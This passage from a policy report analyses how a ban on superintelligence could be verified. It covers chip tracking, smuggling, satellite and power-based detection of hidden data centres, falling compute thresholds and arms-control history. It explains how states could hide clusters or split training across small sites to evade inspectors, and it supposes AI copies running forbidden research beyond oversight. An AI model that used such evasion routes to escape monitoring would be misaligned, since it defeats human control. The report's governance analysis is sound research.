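| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | Computation that the declared work can't account for | The measurements are imprecise |
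| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff choose to report | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's help | Other countries may be unable to confirm it |

A cheater would have to defeat all six layers to hide a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 60 percent chance of catching a given violation. If the layers fail independently, at least one will catch it 99.6 percent of the time. If the three technical layers are useless, at least one of the three that depend on people will still catch it 94 percent of the time. But if those three tend to fail together, for example because the state has frightened everyone involved into silence, the figure could be as low as 60 percent.

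The layers also protect one another, because tampering with chips or sensors takes people, any of whom might expose it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each person involved in a violation had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, a project of that size would have a 94 percent chance of exposure, and a team of 20 would have an 18 percent chance. Secret projects may therefore become easier to hide as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people are needed. Baker and colleagues note, though, that people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centres.

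### From one chip to 100,000

The two experiments with current probes each used a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari used no more than eight at a time. A site with 100,000 chips would have more than 12,000 times as many as their biggest test, and false alarms that are tolerable on one chip could overwhelm inspectors there. If every chip raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, the site would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Kimpson's rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm.

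Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. But false alarms could also come in large groups. If the operator changed its inference software, for example, thousands of chips might suddenly stop matching their reference recordings. Making a probe for every data-centre AI chip in the world would also be a major manufacturing project, since it would take millions of probes. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

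A hostile state would be a much tougher opponent than the researchers who tested these methods. They tried at most 20 types of disguise in any one study, and they designed both the disguises and the detectors. A state could assign hundreds of engineers to disguising its work for years, control the building, and perhaps influence the companies that make the chips. Scher and Thiergart, who assume an opponent like this, say that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research before anyone could use them. They still think governments could verify many agreements soon if those governments granted enough physical access.

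Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They recommend starting with pilot projects, then having leading security experts or intelligence agencies try to defeat the methods, and only then moving to large-scale production. An agreement that took effect before this work was finished would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, whistleblowers and spies.

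Even fully developed methods would probably leave a small share of computation unaccounted for. If training efficiency keeps improving at its historical rate, the 5,900 chips that a power meter might miss today could, three years from now, do training that currently takes about 160,000 chips.

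## How much computing power could stay hidden, and how little may be needed

Monitoring declared sites does not cover chips hidden from inspectors. A covert builder could keep some chips back when an agreement began or acquire new ones afterwards. The risk depends on how many chips it has and how much computation a dangerous system needs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the computation needed falls, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail.

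### Tracking new chips

An AI chip joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, using ASML's machines. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processors to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, processors, packaging and memory have all been in short supply since 2023, so a large secret order would be hard to place.

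Inspectors could therefore count chips at a few factories and follow each one to a declared site. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and would count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be technically sufficient today, because nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. That would change if simpler chips became good enough for dangerous training.

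The politics are harder, because Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, which claims it. But Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors under a separate arrangement, even though it isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China also makes its own AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

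If tracking worked, hidden stocks could not grow, and their share of the world's computing power would shrink each year. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share. The chips would also wear out slowly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, more than 95 percent of a hidden stock would still work after ten years, though old chips may fail more often.

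### Where the existing chips are

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips worldwide. These appear to be H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's other totals in that unit are also about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each type of chip by comparing its top speed with an H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

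A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold only 15 percent of the total, or about 3 million chips. But its search covered only the largest sites and relied on public sources, such as building permits and satellite images. A government could order companies to report their sites. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a few such orders would be enough to locate most of it.

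The hundreds of thousands to millions of chips without a known owner are more worrying. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which would probably be far smaller because the missing chips are unlikely to belong to a single owner.

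Estimates for China vary widely. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If China declared its chips under a treaty, American analysts could not tell from an estimate this rough whether it had left out 100,000.

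China would have a similar problem with American declarations. The five largest American owners together have at least 14 million H100-equivalents. An error of 1 percent in their records would amount to 140,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for a large secret project.

### Smuggling and checks on exports

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with significant uncertainty, of over 100,000 smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024 alone, and reports of at least tens of thousands more in 2025. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could bring China close to the American total, but a covert builder wouldn't need that many chips if 100,000 were enough for one dangerous model.

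Avellar and Grunewald examined ten ways of checking exported chips that the United States could introduce within about a year. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, so they favour checks that exporters or independent auditors could carry out. They rate the ten as follows:

| Check | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low |
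| Visiting the site | High |
| Watching the site through fixed cameras | Medium |
| Directing staff through a live video tour | Medium |
| Asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips | High |
| Timing how quickly chips reply to a signal | High |
| Investigating customers before a sale | Medium |
| Auditing exporters' investigations of customers | Medium |
| Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low |
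| Auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to customers | Medium |

For each random request, the bureau would name chips by serial number, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a buyer had diverted 5 percent of its chips, a request for 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one diverted chip. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the requests would add little work.

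A chip's distance from a trusted server can be checked by timing its reply to a signal, in which the chip also proves its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the trip there and back takes no more than 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Nvidia is developing such a system. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on advanced chips that leave the United States.

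None of these checks is foolproof. Timing checks cannot locate a chip until someone installs it and connects it to a network, and a capable smuggler could distort the measurement. Even site visits can fail. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors while the real servers went to China.

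Avellar and Grunewald suggest the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement. The methods would need considerable changes first, because Chinese inspectors would have little reason to trust servers and embassies run by the United States, and checks on American exports don't cover the chips that Huawei makes.

### What satellites and power records can find

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 draw about 7 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to at least 10 megawatts.

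Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so an analyst would notice one on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

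The evidence that satellites can spot data centres down to about 10 megawatts comes from a single test of a recognition program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are too few to show that small sites can't be detected, since a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Intelligence agencies, with better images and other sources, may do better than Clymer's program, but their opponents might be trying to hide their data centres.

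Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres use power steadily day and night, which distinguishes them from most offices and shops but not from aluminium smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. The true number is probably higher, but still low enough for inspectors to visit them. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's help, which a government running a secret project could prevent.

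Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state actively tried to hide its chips, nobody could fully rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. These limits will also shift, because more efficient chips will let a 10-megawatt site hold more computing power each year.

To find smaller clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews and informers. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within 100 days. They expect finding the rest, down to 16, to take about two years. Their draft treaty gives owners 120 days to declare every cluster above 16, so for more than a year and a half after that deadline, nobody could be sure that every owner had complied.

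### How long a hidden site would need

An H100 does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, which is half its top speed. A run of F operations on N chips therefore takes F/(N × 5 × 10^14) seconds. The table applies this to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP and to Aguirre's limit of 10^27:

| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Could satellites find the site? |
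|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months | Yes, unless the owner hides it very well |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6 years | Probably, if the owner doesn't hide it |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years | Unreliably |
| 100 | 8 months | 630 years | No |
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years | No |

Scher and colleagues estimate times about half as long, such as two years for 16 chips, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic.

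The smallest cluster that satellites reliably find is about 600 times the size of the largest one that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. The hardest cases lie between those sizes, where a violation is both quick and easy to hide. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could be used to break the ban in a little over three weeks, in a building with ordinary cooling equipment. Satellites would probably miss it, so the ban would depend on paperwork and people.

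Dangerous training would be much harder to hide if it took 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site would then need about 63,000 H100s to finish within a year, which is not far below the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to conceal. With 10,000 H100s, the training would take about six years, giving informers and spies a long time to expose it.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Even a thorough search for hidden chips could give little reassurance to a government that believed the lower figure, but one that believed the higher figure could be fairly confident, at least for a while.

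### Why a fixed limit weakens

That confidence would fade as better methods reduced the computation needed for a given capability. Suppose a dangerous system takes R FLOP to train today, the treaty bans runs above T, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. A run within the limit becomes dangerous after

log(R/T) / log(g)

years. If R is 10^27, T is 10^24 and g is 3, this takes a little over six years. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink as well. To give the same protection as 16 chips do now, it would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three.

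The threefold figure, which Scher and colleagues use, comes from a study of models built between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

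C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra computation adds, and b measures the quality of the developers' methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, while k averaged 0.168. The computation needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But the value of k came from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and plausible results range from no yearly fall to a fiftyfold one.

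Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold, and describes the evidence as shoddy. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the fall for developers matching a capability that someone else has already reached. It finds a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, and expects about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 200-fold.

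The central estimates imply very different lifetimes for a treaty's limits:

| Yearly fall in required computation | Source | Years until a thousandfold safety margin disappears | Years until 16 chips can do what 10,000 do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, for developers catching up | 2.3 | 2.1 |

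The higher rates probably overstate progress under a halt. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of better models. In one early example that Epoch AI describes, a small model kept 97 percent of a larger one's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Developers couldn't use this method to reach a capability that no model yet had. A halt would also discourage much of the research behind these gains, even if it couldn't stop all of it.

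*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for doubt. An earlier study had found that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and his colleagues removed algorithmic improvements from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Their experiments and a survey of other research could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

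Researchers trace most of the remaining gain to two changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and learned to balance a model's size against the amount of data it trains on. If future improvements also depend on scale, they will help small clusters less, and the required computation will fall more slowly as it gets smaller.

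This helps a treaty less than it first appears to. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used no more than 10^18 FLOP and that the results for larger runs are extrapolations. Sixteen H100s pass 10^18 FLOP in about two minutes, so even a tiny hidden cluster would work at a much larger scale than the one where Gundlach and his colleagues measured slow progress. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data, which may explain much of the recent gain.

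The price of using AI also falls at a different rate from the compute needed to train it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is partly because chips get cheaper and companies compete, neither of which reduces the number of operations needed to train a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the effect of technical progress by looking at open-weight models, which face more price competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that paper's result as about threefold a year. The 13-fold figure therefore doesn't show how fast a limit on training compute would weaken, though it suggests that running a stolen or downloaded model in secret is getting cheaper.

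### Spreading training across many sites

A covert builder could also divide one training run among many small clusters. Developers normally keep the chips for a run in one place because the chips have to exchange results about once a second. For a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, sending a full set of changes would take about a minute over a link of 25 billion bits a second, which is faster than most connections outside data centres. Researchers are working on methods that exchange data less often, which would reduce the waiting.

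Even an inefficient network could break a low limit. A hundred separate clusters of 16 H100s each would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks if separating them wasted no capacity. If it wasted nine-tenths of their capacity, they would still take only five months. At that efficiency, they would need about 400 years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues anticipate this, and their draft would make a network of small clusters illegal. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 billion bits a second, or if they work together on one task at any distance. It also limits how much memory an unmonitored cluster can have, and would restrict research into training across many sites. Inspectors would still have to discover that the clusters were working together. Their best chance might be that someone talks, since a hundred sites need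 more buyers, landlords and technicians than one.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that such methods might eventually allow training on consumer graphics cards. Their analysis leaves out these cards, as do most proposals for tracking AI chips. If networks of home computers could do dangerous training, counting the chips in data centres would no longer be enough.

### Why research is harder to police than training

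Banning some research would slow the fall in required computation, but the experiments behind better methods can be very small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would let anyone run twice that much without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

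But small experiments aren't always enough. Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so developers have to test them again at greater scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the necessary computation at 10^15 FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10^25. Researchers with eight chips might invent such a method without learning how valuable it was. To find out, they would need larger tests, which would give inspectors a better chance of catching them.

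Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with research restrictions. Five, such as clear statements from national leaders that secret projects are serious offences, prevent violations more than they detect them. The 28 fall into four groups:

| What the measures target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
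| Declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, monitoring of what users ask AI models to do |
| The spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Keeping others from building or stealing AI that can do AI research |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful against secret projects. Governments could reward informants as the American financial regulator does. It pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Software could read all the code in declared organizations and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets.

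Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the code for training runs on declared chips. If a company suddenly used a technique nobody had published, the technique might have come from forbidden research. A covert builder would then have to either risk exposure or use its discovery only on its hidden chips, which would be far fewer.

Making this research a crime might slow it more than inspections would. Scher guesses that the effort devoted to it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law, but calls this guess speculative. If effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, the computation required would fall by about 10 percent a year instead of threefold, and a thousandfold safety margin would last 63 years instead of six. The real effect would probably be smaller, since the researchers who carried on might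 pursue only the most promising ideas.

All of this assumes that people do the research. Today a secret project needs scarce experts as well as chips, and Scher puts the number of people worth monitoring in the thousands or tens of thousands. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips. If, for illustration, one copy of a capable model runs on eight chips, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies day and night. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The same chips could also run the copies' experiments. Inspectors could not interview the copies or offer them asylum.

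Automation would make one part of the inspectors' job easier, because they could read everything an AI on a declared chip wrote, which would be an intolerable intrusion if they did it to a person. Scher also suggests preventing the development of AI that can do this research, for example by allowing no more than 5 percent of a model's training data to be computer code. That would not affect capable models that already exist, which a well-resourced state could probably steal. If such a model could run on a handful of chips, inspectors would have to find nearly every small cluster in the world to be sure nobody was using one for forbidden research.

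## What past arms control shows

No arms control agreement has ever had inspectors who could find every violation. Since 1946, some agreements have survived cheating, while others have collapsed or never taken effect, sometimes because of a single violator or a single refusal.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Under its plan, an international authority would own or manage all nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

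Most of the design came from a State Department report written a few months earlier by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the group did not think inspections alone would be enough. It proposed that the international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any such plant run by anyone else would then be a clear violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants over several countries, so that no state would gain too much by seizing those on its territory if the system broke down.

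Baruch left mining to private companies and added penalties. He thought most countries would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but a country that seized one of the authority's plants might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. That left little time for debate, so he wanted punishment to be swift and certain, with no veto to protect a violator.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he wanted them to wait until afterwards to consider how to enforce the ban. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the great powers would keep their vetoes in the UN Security Council.

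Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs until a late stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining chips were their uranium and the state of their research, and that Washington wanted them to reveal both before it decided whether to continue. But the Americans had a reason to disarm last, since they had sent much of their army home and relied on the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe.

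Baruch treated the veto as the central issue, but several American critics thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, and other states could go to war whatever the voting rules. The same would be true of a superintelligence treaty between the United States and China, though a rule against vetoes could still speed up inspections and milder penalties.

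The Commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials thought Soviet industry was too backward to catch up soon, so they saw little need to compromise. Documents discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. But forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would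 never have given up building his own bomb.

One failed negotiation can't prove that such agreements are impossible, but it suggests that states should try to reach one before anyone has the weapon. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so nobody would have to disarm first. The dispute over the order of steps could still return in a milder form, because the leader would have to give up its advantage while the follower revealed its secrets to a stronger rival.

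### Cheating on the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognizes five countries as nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors account for their nuclear material. They may still enrich uranium for power stations, using equipment that can also produce material for a bomb.

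Four countries tested this system in different ways:

| Country | What it did | How long it went unseen | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Built six bombs before joining the treaty | Other states suspected a programme by 1977, but it admitted to the bombs only in 1993 | It dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 |
| Iraq | Tried to enrich uranium in secret while a member | About ten years, until the 1991 Gulf War | Forced disarmament, sanctions and the 2003 invasion |
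| North Korea | Hid some of its plutonium production while a member | Inspectors found discrepancies in 1992, within months of starting work | A partial freeze in 1994, withdrawal in 2003 and a bomb test in 2006 |
| Iran | Hid enrichment work while a member | About 17 years, until exiles exposed a site in 2002 | Sanctions, a 2015 deal that later collapsed, and Israeli and American air strikes in 2025 |

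South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It built them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not break the treaty by doing so. IAEA inspectors later checked its account by comparing production records with the uranium that remained. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that a country had given up a superintelligence, because the country could keep a copy of the weights on a few drives.

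Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors in Iraq checked only the nuclear material and sites that Iraq declared. Iraq worked secretly on nuclear weapons elsewhere, including in other buildings at a site the inspectors visited. Inspectors who monitored only declared AI chips could miss secret AI development in the same way. After the war, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

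A decade later, Iraq's secrecy made it easier for American intelligence agencies to make the opposite mistake. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They had very little direct evidence, but Iraq had hidden its weapons work so well before that the lack of evidence did not reassure them. The United States invaded in 2003, partly because it believed the programmes were still active.

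Other governments detected the first signs of North Korea's cheating fourteen years before its first bomb test. They negotiated, supplied aid, imposed sanctions and considered air strikes, but failed to prevent the test. The members of a superintelligence treaty could expect to have far less time to respond.

Iran's record is more encouraging. The 2015 deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran then began to exceed the limits. Even so, Iran was not known to have built a bomb by the time of the 2025 air strikes, 23 years after the exiles' disclosure.

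President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit their spread, though American and Soviet security guarantees also gave many countries less reason to want a bomb.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but if the suspect is a permanent member of the Council, it can veto an investigation.

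The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and, at about the same time, secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

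Nobody punished Russia. It agreed to let American and British experts visit some sites, but the visits soon stopped, and it never let them into several military laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. Without verification, a state in a trust dilemma may cheat because it wrongly suspects its rival of cheating.

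The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a much stronger verification system. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check them. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. MIRI's draft superintelligence treaty, by contrast, would require unanimous approval before a challenge inspection could begin. Yet no OPCW member has requested one. Governments may be reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind an accusation. They may also worry about finding nothing, or about provoking a demand to inspect their own sites. A superintelligence treaty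 could avoid some of these problems by requiring a set number of surprise inspections every year, so that an inspection would not imply an accusation.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors soon doubted that it had declared everything. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chlorine as a weapon in 2014 and sarin in 2017. The United States launched missile strikes in 2017 and, with Britain and France, again in 2018. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

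Chemical weapons have killed many people in Syria, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has survived their use. The victims provided some of the clearest evidence of the violations. Waiting for visible harm would be a much worse way to discover that someone had secretly built superintelligence.

### When inspections reveal too much

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer an agreement that leaves them equally secure at lower cost. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare because rivals fear both cheating and the inspections needed to detect it. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors may also learn how to attack it.

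In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another monitors it. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that they deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement. The first requirement sets a minimum chance of detection and the second sets a maximum, so a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. For example, if deterring cheating takes a 70 percent chance of detection, but inspections that achieve more than 60 percent expose too many military secrets, no level of inspection will satisfy both states.

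The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring state would see any violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This is a strong argument for developing equipment that gives inspectors only a pass or a fail. However, a country that had dispersed its AI researchers under a treaty might respond more slowly than one that had never signed.

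Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on the arms races involving Iraq, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War. Together these account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared they would expose its own military weaknesses. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could count the ships without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

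The three settings were chosen because they differ widely in period, in the weapons to be limited and in the states involved. They can't show exactly how often the problem prevents agreements, but the theory suggests that a superintelligence treaty would be hardest to reach with secretive states, and with any state that keeps other secrets at the inspected sites, because inspections are riskier for them. For example, it would be difficult for a state to admit a rival's inspectors to a data centre that runs military software alongside a company's AI.

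Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a country's first few weapons change the balance of power more than a few added to a hundred. The same reasoning suggests that a ban on superintelligence, which is also a limit of zero, would need close monitoring.

### Telling forbidden projects from ordinary ones

Inspectors need less access when a weapon looks nothing like its civilian relatives. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies to see how this affects arms control. They asked how easily observers could distinguish military from civilian uses, and how "integrated" each technology was, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy used it. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases:

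| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early space technology. States reached agreements on both | Warships, aircraft, tanks. States reached many agreements, with few or limited inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons. States reached agreements in three of six cases | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology. States reached one agreement in five cases, the weak Biological Weapons Convention |

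Long-range missiles became easier to limit when they stopped looking like space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets used well-known launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

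Space weapons became harder to control. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armies and businesses had also come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could reveal too much.

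Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control has a "dead zone" where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they expect AI to fall into it. The pattern is only suggestive, because they assigned the categories themselves and some contain very few cases. They propose regulating how states behave instead of what they possess. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done, which makes the idea a poor fit for superintelligence.

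A chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues proposes moving AI out of the dead zone. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would make military AI recognizable, for instance by requiring special hardware or watermarks. This could help with autonomous weapons but would do less about superintelligence, which could be just as dangerous if a civilian company built it.

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

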